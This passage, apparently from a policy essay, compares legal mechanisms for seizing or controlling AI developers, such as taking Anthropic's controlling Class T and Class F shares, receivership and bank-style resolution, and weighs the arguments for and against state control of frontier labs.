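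The court's measures therefore gave its officials control of the head office within a week, but not of the factory in Dongguan. If an AI developer had a data centre abroad with its own copy of the weights, and the local managers sided with the old leadership, new directors might have no practical way to stop the model there. It would be harder to cut off than a factory that needs a steady supply of wafers, because running a copied model takes only chips and electricity.

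### Taking two shares in Anthropic

A government could also try to gain a majority of the votes by forcing shareholders to sell. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) starts with a hypothetical company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Forcing the sale of all of them would cost $200 million, but 51% would be enough for control and would cost $102 million. At Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, 51% would still cost $765 billion.

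But at Anthropic, voting control is separate from economic ownership. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has a Class T share that lets it appoint most of the board, and an entity called Founder LLC has a Class F share with 50.1% of the voting power. Neither share has any claim on the company's economic value. Porcaro argues that a government could gain control of Anthropic by taking only these two shares, and would owe far less in compensation than the company is worth. He thinks other AI companies with similar structures may be vulnerable too, though he considers such a seizure unlikely in the near future.

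Such a seizure would need legal authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The mills kept working because the government told the companies' own presidents to keep running them on its behalf. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman lacked this power. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar power in 1947.

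A president who took Anthropic's two shares without a statute would probably lose in court for the same reason Truman did. The decision against Truman came 55 days after he seized the mills, and the companies got them back intact. If the government used a similar delay to copy a developer's weights, a court could order it to return the company but could not be sure of recovering every copy.

Even if Congress authorised it, the government would owe just compensation, which American courts usually measure by the owner's loss, not the government's gain. This helps Porcaro's argument, because the trust and Founder LLC would lose power but no dividends. He accepts that the compensation would not be zero, since control of Anthropic is worth something. A court that valued control at 1% of the company would award $15 billion.

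The other shareholders would be a bigger risk to the discount. If the seizure cut the share price by a fifth, they would lose $300 billion, and they would argue that the government had in effect taken their property as well. Porcaro thinks their case might be surprisingly weak, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its purpose ahead of profit, and its filing warned investors that the trust might act against their interests. That is a fair point, but investors who accepted this risk from a trust with a stated purpose did not obviously accept it from whichever administration was in power. Porcaro also notes that an "effective taking" would be easier to prove if the government shut the company down, and a safety regulator might want to do something close to that with the company's main model.

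A simpler obstacle could be that many companies' charters cancel founders' extra votes when the shares change hands. Under such a clause, the government might end up with two ordinary shares, unless Congress had overridden the charter.

The plan's greatest weakness may be that staff can leave. OpenAI's board had full legal control of the company when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Porcaro thinks engineers might also leave if the government seized a developer. California law would let them join a competitor the next day.

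A government could offer key engineers money to stay, as the FDIC did. An extra $1 million each for 1,000 of them would cost $1 billion, less than six days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But many of them have shares worth far more than that, and some joined because of what they believed the company stood for. Fewer might leave after a takeover by a court-appointed official for a stated safety reason than after one by a government that wanted the model for itself, though nobody has tried either at an AI developer.

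### The argument over state control

Supporters of public authority start from the developers' own warnings. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of what it could do in a cyberattack. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a company which does this has already accepted the main premise behind state control, which is that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Supporters think people whom voters can remove should decide who gets access, rather than executives who profit from the decision. A government can also coordinate with other states and order cloud companies to act, which no developer can do alone.

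Other supporters of public ownership want the public to share in AI companies' profits. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would claim 50% of every "systemically important" AI company and pay the proceeds to Americans each year. Receiving half the profits would not by itself make a model safer, and it might give the government a reason to keep a lucrative model running.

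Critics object to both kinds of control. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that officials would choose which firms and technical methods to support, which would weaken competition and innovation. He also sees a danger to free speech, and prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, points out that the US government already has stakes in 40 companies, beginning with 9.9% of Intel in August 2025. She describes these as bids for control with no exit strategy. British Steel went from temporary directions to nationalisation in 15 months, which gives some support to that worry, although its owner was losing money and an AI developer might not be.

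Political misuse is the more serious objection when the asset is a frontier model. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War fell out because the company would not let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A government that controlled the board could drop both limits immediately. The Cairo Review also mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency that relies on a model is a poor judge of whether to switch it off. State control could also make other countries treat every American developer as part of the military, and push users towards open models, particularly Chinese ones, that Washington cannot restrict.

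These objections are strongest where the executive both decides that a takeover is necessary and runs the company, as a British minister could under the 2025 Act. They are weaker against an independent official whom a court appoints for a limited purpose and period. The statute would have to create this difference. It could forbid the government from using the model, copying the weights or changing the developer's rules on military use during a takeover, and give the developer's old management the right to go to court if the government broke these rules.

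Supporters of stronger control could fairly reply that courts are slow and that an independent official might hesitate in a crisis, but the government would not need to control the company in the first hours. It can order the developer to stop and, if the developer refuses, enforce the order through a notice to the cloud providers. Control of the management matters afterwards, when somebody has to decide what may restart.

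### The mechanisms compared

The last column of the table assumes that each mechanism applied to an AI developer without changes to its present purpose.

| Mechanism | Who appoints or acts | What passes | How fast | Who pays | What happens to a running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English sequestration | A court, after contempt | Possession of the company's property | Weeks or months | The seized property | The sequestrators may hold the hardware but have no clear duty to manage the model |
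| Receiver | A court | Management of the business | A day in urgent cases, sometimes years | Usually the business | The receiver decides, with the existing staff |
| Monitor | A court, or a regulator under a settlement | Access to information | Weeks | The company | The old managers keep running it |
| Special administration | A court, at a minister's or regulator's request | Management of the company | Days, if prepared | The company, often with government loans | It stays in service, because continuity comes first |
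| Bank resolution | A regulator | All the powers of managers and shareholders | A weekend | Shareholders and creditors, then an industry fund | Critical services continue under a plan written in advance |
| Directions as at British Steel | A minister | Power to instruct the company or act as the company | A day once the law exists | The government, which may not get the money back | It stays in use, because the Act allows nothing else |
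| Custody of shares as at Nexperia | A court, at the request of insiders | Votes, but not economic value | A day to suspend the chief executive, a week to move the shares | The company | New directors decide, but managers abroad may ignore them |
| Taking Anthropic's two controlling shares | The government, with authority from Congress | Votes, but almost no economic value | Days once the law exists | Taxpayers | A new board decides, if enough engineers stay |
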